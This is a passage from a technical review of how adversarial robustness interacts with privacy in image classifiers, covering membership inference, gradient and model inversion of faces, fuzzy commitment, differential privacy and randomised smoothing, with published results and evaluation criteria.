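Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that robust training can either raise or lower membership leakage. The proof concerns a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which every feature has mean yμ and standard deviation σ. It measures leakage by the *loss gap*, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data. With n training examples and a budget of ε, Hayes's formulas imply that robust training widens the gap when:

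cosh(nμε/σ²) > exp(nε²/2σ²)

Here cosh(t) is the average of eᵗ and e⁻ᵗ. For features as faint as those in the earlier worked example (μ = 0.1, σ = 1) and a budget of 0.05, robust training narrows the gap if there are fewer than about 105 training examples and widens it if there are more.

At a perturbation budget of 2μ, robust training narrows the gap for every size of training set. This result is of limited use because a change that large turns a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other. Hayes accepts that such inputs are not really adversarial examples.

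The effect of training-set size also appears in real networks at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Hayes trained classifiers on between 100 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 images, the robust models leaked less than the ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell for both, but faster for the ordinary models, so the robust models eventually leaked more. The result for large training sets matters more in practice, because few people would deploy a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 20 to 50 images per class.

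### Tests with a stronger attack

Average accuracy is an outdated measure of membership leakage. An attack that is right 55% of the time might be slightly better than guessing about everyone, or certain about a few people. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should instead report how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as 0.1%. They also introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in which the attacker trains many models with a given image and many without it, then checks which group the target model's confidence on that image fits better.

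Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, showed that how membership inference attacks compare depends heavily on the measure used. On ordinary CIFAR-100 models, a simple confidence attack was right 75.6% of the time and LiRA 80.3%. With the false-positive rate limited to 0.1%, the confidence attack identified only 0.08% of members, while LiRA identified 25.7%. The images a model memorises most are often unusual, and its confidence on them stays fairly low, so a simple confidence threshold misses them.

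They then used LiRA to retest adversarial training, with 128 models for each training method. The table includes TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's outputs for original and altered images, and AWP, which also perturbs the model's weights during training. The accuracy gap is the difference between training and test accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy gap | CIFAR-10 members identified | CIFAR-100 accuracy gap | CIFAR-100 members identified |
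|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2 | 8.2% | 29.7 | 34.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 17.0 | 23.8% | 48.2 | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 16.2 | 17.9% | 49.0 | 60.2% |
| AWP | 10.6 | 10.6% | 30.9 | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 11.4 | 12.4% | 44.6 | 57.5% |

The main finding from 2019 therefore still holds under a much better attack. Standard adversarial training almost triples the share of members identified on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on CIFAR-100. However, Li and colleagues conclude that, among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones do not necessarily leak more.

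They also question the role of overfitting in leakage. Across different kinds of data augmentation on CIFAR-10, the correlation between leakage and the accuracy gap was 0.708 with the simple attack but only 0.221 with LiRA. However, their results for adversarial training fit the overfitting explanation better than these correlations suggest. On CIFAR-10, the five methods in the table rank in the same order by accuracy gap as by leakage, and on CIFAR-100 only the top two swap places.

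More recent work suggests that these figures overstate the risk in practice. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA becomes much weaker when developers work to reduce overfitting, and weaker still when they start from a pretrained model. Both measures also made the models more accurate. The individuals LiRA flags at very low false-positive rates vary considerably between runs.

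The same paper points out that members are usually rare among the records an attacker might test. If only 1% of the records were members, then at the table's rates for CIFAR-10, 71% of the images LiRA flags on the adversarially trained model would be members, compared with 45% on the ordinary one. If half were members, both figures would be about 99%.

An attacker can also use adversarial examples to infer membership. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of steps needed to turn an image into an adversarial example reliably indicates whether the model trained on that image. This fits the idea that training detectably changes a model's behaviour around its training images.

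The 2026 survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* still describes the conflict as general, applying to both empirical and provable defences and growing with robustness. That claim is too strong, given the results on Fashion-MNIST, on small training sets and with AWP.

### Rebuilding images from a training update

In *federated learning*, several participants train one model without pooling their data. A server sends them the current weights. Each participant uses its own images to calculate how the loss changes with each weight, and sends these gradients back. An input gradient instead measures how the loss changes with each pixel.

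The updates can still reveal the images. *TIGER* (2026), which presents an attack on transformer networks, distinguishes a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives from one that tampers with the model to extract more. The attacks on robust models described here need only the first kind. In its basic form, gradient inversion looks for an image that would have produced the same update:

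find the z that minimises D( ∇L(θ, z, y), g )

Here g is the update the attacker saw, ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the weights θ, and D measures how far apart the two are.

Gao, Tang and Huang (2021), in *Model Robustness Will Hurt Data Privacy?*, a talk at the Hack In The Box security conference, applied this method to robust and ordinary models. They started from random noise and scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer to the original:

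| Network and data | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR | 1.47 | 15.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR | 5.02 | 11.72 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR | 0.53 | 13.58 |
| Small network, MNIST | 4.83 | 14.11 |

A ratio of 1.47 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 84% of the full brightness range, which leaves nothing recognisable. At 15.78 decibels the error is about 16%, so the picture is rough but close to the original.

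The improvement disappeared at very large training budgets. For PreActResNet-18, the ratio rose from 14.56 at a budget of 4/255 to 16.43 at 16/255, then fell to 1.28 at 32/255, slightly worse than for the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues conclude that robustness and leakage are not simply positively or negatively correlated.

### Large batches

Participants in federated learning normally average their gradients over a batch of images, which makes gradient inversion harder. Recovering each image from the average is a little like recovering two numbers from their sum. Zhang, Chen and Li (2022) found in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* that adversarial training helps an attacker separate the images.

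Their attack first recovers each image's features, meaning the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The last layer has a set of weights for each class. If image i is the only one in its batch with label y, the gradient for that class's weights is proportional to:

−(1 − pᵢ)·rᵢ + Σ over other images j of pⱼ·rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the image's feature vector and pᵢ is the score the model gives it for class y. The other terms are contamination from the rest of the batch, where pⱼ is the score the model gives image j for class y. An adversarial example lowers the score for the correct class, which makes the first term larger. In the researchers' two-image example, pᵢ is 0.3 and pⱼ is 0.2, so the gradient is proportional to −0.7r₁ + 0.2r₂. If an ordinary model had scores of 0.98 and 0.01, the gradient would be proportional to −0.02r₁ + 0.01r₂, and the contamination would be larger relative to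 the first term.

The attacker then searches for an image with the recovered features. This works much better on a robust model because images with the same robust features tend to look alike, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with matched activations illustrated.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs in batches of 256. With a ResNet-18, they recovered the features almost perfectly for about 3,500 images from the robust model and fewer than 1,000 from the ordinary one. Many of the final images from robust models showed a recognisable object, sometimes with details such as the branches behind a bird, while those from ordinary models were meaningless patterns.

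The attack's assumption about labels is restrictive. In a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, some images will almost certainly share a label. About 77% of the images would still have a unique label, so the attack could work on most of them. But the reported result for each image is the best of five batches, which leaves out many of the failures a real attacker would meet.

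This kind of dependence on favourable conditions was common at the time. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks became much weaker when their assumptions were relaxed. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how attackers have since adopted generative priors and extended gradient inversion to large batches, repeated rounds of training and language models. Large batches are therefore no longer a good defence for ordinary models either. Zhang and colleagues used only a simple penalty that favours smooth images, and a stronger prior might narrow the difference they found, as it seems to in model inversion.

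### Memorisation and visible features

Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, also tends to be easier against robust models, though not necessarily for the same reason as the other attacks. Khaled and colleagues found that the copies inherit some of the robustness.

Membership inference requires a model to behave differently on its training images than on other images, but model inversion can work without this difference. If a classifier recognised every new photograph of a person as reliably as its training photographs, an attacker could not infer membership from its accuracy but could still use it to reconstruct a good likeness of that person.

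By contrast, model inversion failed on the model that Torp and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, but anyone who knew an image's assigned label could identify members with more than 99% accuracy just by checking whether the model gave that label.

Gradient inversion is closer to model inversion than membership inference is, because its final step also relies on features that correspond to something visible. It works even if the model has memorised nothing, because the update comes directly from the private images. Zhang and colleagues used images from ImageNet's validation set, which are not training images. Their first step, however, benefits from the low scores of adversarial examples. This side effect of adversarial training has no counterpart in an attack on a finished model.

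It is well established that standard adversarial training on ordinary-sized datasets increases membership leakage, but because of these differences, that finding is little evidence about whether a robust face classifier reveals better likenesses of the people in its training data.

More training data, or a method that makes robustness carry over better to new images, should reduce membership leakage. Neither would necessarily prevent model inversion from recovering a person's face, because the classifier would still have to learn what distinguishes that person from everyone else.

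## Attempts to build a classifier that is both robust and private

Perhaps no face classifier can be both robust and private, because it has to learn what sets each person apart. Suppose a classifier is so robust that it accepts an image as person X only if the image looks like X to people. Then anyone who finds an image it accepts has found a likeness of X. Torp and colleagues come close to this argument when they suggest that robust models may inherently compromise privacy.

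### When the argument holds

If every image the model accepts looks like X, a successful search for an accepted image must find one that looks like X. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only if the model is that robust and the search succeeds.

No existing model is that robust. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only near its training images, but the argument is about every possible image. Reznik and colleagues generated more than a thousand pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, so at least one classifier was wrong each time. An ordinary face classifier also assigns one of its names to every picture, including those of strangers, so "accepting" an image has to mean scoring it above some threshold.

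The search also has to be feasible. An attacker can generate random faces and test each one, but if the model accepts one face in a million, this takes about a million attempts. Following the gradient makes the search much shorter, and the Plug and Play Attack needs at most 14,000 gradient calculations per person. To follow the gradient, the attacker needs the weights and a score that rises gradually as a face becomes more like X.

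Robustness doesn't require such a gradual rise. A function could output "yes" for every likeness of X and "no" for everything else. It would be perfectly robust, but a search couldn't use its gradient because there would be no intermediate values to follow.

The attacker's generator must also be able to produce X. Good generators exist for faces, but there may be none for an unusual kind of medical scan.

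### Matching without storing the face

Cryptographers have designed functions that tolerate noise without having a gradient. The designs build on how websites store passwords. A site stores only a password's *hash*, the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. This fails for faces and fingerprints because no two readings are identical, and changing a single bit of the input changes the whole hash.

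Juels and Wattenberg proposed a solution in 1999, the fuzzy commitment scheme. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) so different from one another that a slightly damaged one can still be recognised. Take a code with only two codewords, 000 and 111, and a person whose biometric reading, or *template*, is 101:

1. At enrolment, the system picks a codeword at random, say 111. It stores the hash of 111 and the string 010, which has a 1 wherever the template and the codeword differ.
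2. Later, the person gives a slightly different reading, 100. The system flips the bits marked in 010 and gets 110.
3. The nearest codeword to 110 is 111. Its hash matches the stored one, so the system accepts the reading.

The system tolerates one wrong bit but never stores the template. The string 010 on its own fits two templates, 101 and 010. Checking each against the hash would show which is right, but a real code has far too many codewords to try.

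Dodis, Reyzin and Smith generalised the idea in 2004. They defined a *secure sketch* as public data that lets someone with a close enough reading recover the original template, and a *fuzzy extractor* as a method that also turns the template into a random secret key. The field of biometric template protection applies these and related methods to faces, irises and fingerprints.

Using such a scheme for faces would first require a network that turns each photograph into bits. The network could learn to do this from public photographs, so its weights need not contain anything about the enrolled people. It would have to be robust itself, or a tiny change to a photograph could alter too many bits. In principle, a system can therefore recognise a face robustly without exposing that face to a gradient search.

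### Faces are too easy to guess

The protection depends on how unpredictable the template is. If an attacker's best single guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, the template has m bits of *min-entropy*. For a template of n bits and a code with 2ᵏ codewords, the amount that stays hidden after the system publishes the difference string is at least:

m − (n − k)

A code that tolerates more errors needs codewords that are further apart, so it has fewer of them, which makes k smaller and may leak more of the template. One standard code has n = 511 and k = 76 and corrects up to 85 wrong bits. If the template were completely random, 76 bits would stay hidden, which is too many to guess. If it had only 400 bits of min-entropy, the formula would give −35, and the scheme would not guarantee that any bits stay hidden. Templates made from faces are far from random, because features such as age, sex and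 head shape affect many bits at once.

Even with a better code, an attacker with a copy of the stored data can test generated faces without anyone noticing. If the system accepts one stranger in a million, the attacker needs about a million faces, which is equivalent to 20 bits of security. Testing them takes about 17 minutes at a thousand faces per second. With a deliberately slow hash that takes a second per guess, it would take 12 days on one processor. Even a system that never confused two people would offer at most 33 bits against someone with a photograph of everyone alive, because there are only about 8 billion people.

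In the fuzzy commitment scheme, a successful guess gives the attacker X's exact template as well as a lookalike. The attacker recovers the template by combining the codeword with the stored string, and a decoder network may be able to turn that template back into a face.

The cryptographic reply therefore refutes the claim that tolerating noise must expose the template, but it doesn't make a face recogniser that anyone can copy safe. Strong protection would also need a limit on guesses, such as a secure chip that locks after a few failures, and the attacker would then no longer have white-box access. The reply applies only to recognising enrolled individuals, and a classifier that diagnoses diseases from scans, for example, has no single template per class to protect.

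### Training with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can affect the finished model. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, state it for a training procedure A, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

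In this formula and the rest of the discussion of differential privacy, ε is the privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget. At ε = 1, adding or removing one photograph can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ.

The usual method for private training is *DP-SGD*. At each training step, it computes each image's gradient for the weights, shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold C, adds up the gradients of the batch, and adds random noise in proportion to C. This limits how far any single image can move the weights, and the noise hides most of that image's effect.

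Differential privacy directly limits membership inference, which adversarial training tends to make easier. At ε = 2 and a tiny δ, no membership attack on equal numbers of members and non-members can be right more than about 88% of the time. A remaining question is whether the noise added for privacy makes the model less robust.

Tursynbek and colleagues found that private training usually makes a network less robust. On MNIST digits, their private network was 96.53% accurate and their ordinary one 99.14%. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced these figures to 60.89% and 80.44%. Under fog, blur and other everyday distortions, the networks averaged 74.73% and 90.72%. With a high threshold C, however, the private network seemed to withstand large perturbations unusually well.

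*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) showed that this benefit was probably an illusion. In such settings, most of the private network's gradients were zero and the rest were very large, so attacks that follow gradients got stuck. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels, fooled one of these networks on 98.3% of digits, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. At the lowest threshold, an attack needed larger changes to fool one private network design on every digit than to fool its ordinary counterpart, but smaller changes for the other design.

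*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites Boenisch and colleagues for a rise in the success of privacy attacks from 19% to 95%. But these numbers match their results for the Boundary Attack, which makes adversarial examples and reveals nothing about the training data.

### Private models that are robust

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained only the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10, after the network had been pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, and used ε = 2 for the private versions. They also tuned the threshold C and the learning rate, neither of which affects the privacy guarantee, for the highest robust accuracy.

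| Training of the last layer | Unaltered images | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.29% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 92.87% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.69% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| Private and adversarial | 90.46% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| Adversarial only | 93.42% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

The two private models without adversarial training have the same privacy guarantee, but their robust accuracy differs by 69 percentage points at an attack budget of 4/255. So poor settings could explain some of the earlier negative results, as Bu and Zhang suggest. With adversarial training, the private model is still 13 points less robust at 8/255 than the non-private one.

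All the attacks in this study follow gradients, so they could have missed the kind of gradient masking that Boenisch and colleagues found. That seems unlikely, because the accuracy of the private model tuned for robustness kept falling as the perturbation budget grew, reaching 1.2% at 16/255. With gradient masking, the accuracy would have leveled off.

The success did not extend to faces. Bu and Zhang also trained all the layers of a ResNet-18 to tell whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling. Robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 was about 1% with or without differential privacy. They had not tuned these models for robustness, and detecting a smile is a different task from identifying a person.

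Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a theoretical reason for the fragility of privately trained networks. In their model, what a network learns depends on the ratio of a feature's strength to that of the privacy noise. The noise also leaves random weights unrelated to the classes, which add an adversarial error proportional to √T·d·σ, where T is the number of training steps, d the number of inputs and σ the strength of the noise. The error grows with only the square root of T because the random steps partly cancel, and it grows with d because an attacker can exploit every input at once.

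This effect can be large. In the earlier worked example, the robust classifier, which uses only the visible feature, is 84.1% accurate, or 78.8% under attack. Adding a random weight with standard deviation 0.1 to each of the 400 faint features reduces accuracy to about 67%, and accuracy under attack to less than 1%.

But the model still has its weight on the visible feature. A generator that can produce only visible changes would filter out the random weights and find the feature as easily as before. So noise in the weights can make a model fragile without protecting it against inversion.

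Bu and Zhang's success depended on public pretraining, but Xu and Chen prove that such pretraining helps less as the features of the public and private data diverge.

### Two guarantees in one model

Adversarial training is awkward to combine with DP-SGD because it trains on altered copies of each image, and each copy gives the image another way to influence the weights. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) averages the gradients of an image and all its copies before clipping the average to DP-SGD's threshold. The limit on the image's influence is then the same however many copies there are, so the privacy guarantee doesn't change. The copies can be adversarial examples or images with random noise, which take less compute to make.

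At prediction time, their method (DP-CERT) uses randomised smoothing, with a vote over the noisy copies instead of an average of their scores. If the most common class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the answer provably stays the same within a distance of:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT correctly classified and certified up to 2.5 times as many images as the leading earlier method, with the same privacy guarantee.

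The earlier *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the mathematics of differential privacy to the pixels of an input instead of the records in a training set. It guarantees that changing a few pixels won't change the prediction. The title can be misleading, because the paper describes this guarantee as orthogonal to protecting training data.

In theory, DP-CERT comes closest to being both robust and private, since a single model has proven limits on how much it reveals about each training image and how much small input changes can affect its predictions. However, its privacy guarantee covers individual images, while model inversion is used to recover features that many images share.

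### One photograph or one person

Suppose X appears in 30 training photographs, about as many as each person in CelebA, and each photograph has a guarantee of ε = 1. Replacing one photograph can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e, so replacing all 30 can change it by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The guarantee for X as a person is therefore ε = 30, which is no practical protection.

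The allowance δ makes things worse, because it grows with each replacement:

δ · (1 + e + e² + … + e²⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹² · δ

With δ = 10⁻⁵, as in Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments, this comes to about 60 million. A probability can't exceed 1, so the combined guarantee no longer rules out anything, even a perfect likeness. These are worst-case limits, and a real model may leak much less.

A developer could instead treat all of X's photographs as one record. This gives a meaningful guarantee, but recognition itself sets a limit on how strong it can be. Imagine two training sets of 530 people that are identical except that in one of them the photographs labelled X show somebody else. A model trained on that set has no reason to connect X's face with X's name, so it will do so about one time in 530. If the model trained on the real photographs recognises X 90% of the time, then, ignoring δ:

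0.9 ≤ e^ε / 530, so ε ≥ ln(477) ≈ 6.2

Any accurate recogniser must exceed this value, including the fuzzy commitment scheme, which hides the face from a gradient search but still recognises X. An accurate recogniser therefore can't provide strong differential privacy for a whole person, but this doesn't prove that the face leaks. Experiments are needed to determine whether DP-SGD protects against inversion.

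### Hiding the signal from attackers who can only query

*Robust Privacy* includes one such experiment in the tests of its own defence, which tries to make robustness itself a source of privacy. The defence is meant for services that return only a predicted name and keep the weights and scores secret.

An attacker can still invert such a service. In the attack they tested, the attacker submits many slightly altered versions of a generated face and observes which ones get a different name. The attacker uses these to locate the boundary of the person's class, then moves the face away from it, towards a more typical likeness. Randomised smoothing removes this signal for alterations within the distance R.

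The target model recognised 1,000 people from CelebA, and the attack targeted 100 of them. Each smoothed prediction here is a vote over 100 noisy copies:

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
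| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Random wrong name 5% of the time | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.10, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time. Taking votes from more copies improves both accuracy and resistance to the attack. At σ = 0.08, going from 10 copies to 100 raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and lowered attack success from 12% to 8%, but took ten times the computation per query.

Smoothing clearly beats DP-SGD in this test. The DP-SGD models had ε values between 3 million and 115 million, which are too large for a meaningful formal privacy guarantee, so any protection came from clipping and noise in practice. The accuracy figures may be too high for every method, because the 1,000 images used to measure accuracy may have been among the training images. The undefended model's score of 100% is suspiciously high, given that Torp and colleagues' ordinary CelebA models recognised about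 84% to 86% of test images.

*Robust Privacy* also includes a theorem about protecting a user's input from a third party who sees the prediction. If the prediction is constant within a distance R with confidence 1 − α, someone who sees only the prediction has at most a ½ + α/2 probability of correctly identifying which of two inputs within that distance produced it. In a test on insurance records, an attacker who knew everything about a person except age could narrow it down to a range of 23.5 years without smoothing and 30 years with heavy smoothing. The theorem doesn't apply to model inversion, because the attacker chooses the input and already knows it, so the evidence for protection against inversion is only experimental.

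That experiment used the attack's recommended settings and did not adapt the attack to the defence. An attacker could try larger alterations that reach beyond the constant region. For σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is only 0.12, which is about a quarter of one brightness step per value when spread evenly over a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture with brightness from 0 to 1.

An attacker can also copy the model and run a white-box inversion attack on the copy, using its weights and gradients. *Robust Privacy* reports that smoothing did not prevent copying on CIFAR-10, where the copy became less accurate only as the original did. No one has tested whether such a copy would be good enough to reveal faces.

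Smoothing offers no protection once the weights are public, because it is a step added around the model that anyone with the weights can leave out. An attacker might even prefer to keep it. Kaur and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers have more visible gradients, and in Peng and colleagues' experiments, averaging gradients over noisy pictures slightly improved an inversion attack.

### Noise on the output

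A related family of defences changes the scores that a service returns. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists a 2021 method by Wen and colleagues in this group. The method uses adversarial examples against the attacker. The defender trains an inversion network like the one an attacker would use, calculates which small change to the scores would increase its error most, and applies that change without altering the top class. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 might become 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25.

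This defence never changes the predicted class, so it doesn't reduce accuracy or robust accuracy. A developer could therefore add it to an adversarially trained model, which would address the finding by Teterwak and colleagues that a robust model's scores contain more detail about the input.

The protection is limited in the same way as smoothing. An attacker who has the weights can compute the original scores, while one who doesn't can train an inversion network on the altered scores or use only the predicted names, as in the attack on *Robust Privacy*. Returning wrong names at random is a crude defense against attacks that use only names, and it barely worked in the same experiment.

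Both approaches suggest a practical compromise of training a robust model, keeping its weights secret, limiting the number of queries and restricting what each answer reveals. These measures make inversion through the service harder, but the model itself remains vulnerable, so a single leak of the weights would defeat them.

### What a demonstration would have to report

Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without a matching loss of robustness when an attacker has the model's weights. None of the 13 training methods they tested on FaceScrub both reduces reconstruction and preserves robustness. A convincing joint defence would have to combine the robustness of their adversarially trained models with the low leakage of their anti-adversarially trained ones.

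The robustness test should use AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255 and at very small ones. It should report results for gradient-free attacks separately, given what Boenisch and colleagues found. The natural comparison is an adversarially trained model of the same design, since it is easy to be more robust than an undefended model.

For privacy, Smith and colleagues propose that a defence should survive an attacker who adapts to it, and that more than one evaluator should judge the results. At a minimum, the attacker should change the loss and the step size. The attacker should also know how the defence works, remove any part that sits outside the weights, try attacks that use only scores or names, and train an undefended copy to invert instead. The defence should be judged by the highest leakage from any of these attacks. The comparison should include an undefended model whose training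 stopped at the same accuracy as the defended model.

Evaluators disagree most about robust models, so human judges are more important for testing a defence meant to be both robust and private than for testing other defences. Fredrikson and colleagues' line-up test would work if the line-up included lookalikes and the judges did not know which model produced the reconstruction. Repeating the test over several training runs on at least two sets of faces would show whether the result was due to chance.

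Researchers who claim a formal guarantee for a defence should state whether the guarantee covers a photograph or a person, give both ε and δ, and name the public data used for pretraining. If the public data include people the classifier is supposed to protect, the guarantee does not cover what the model learned about them from that data.
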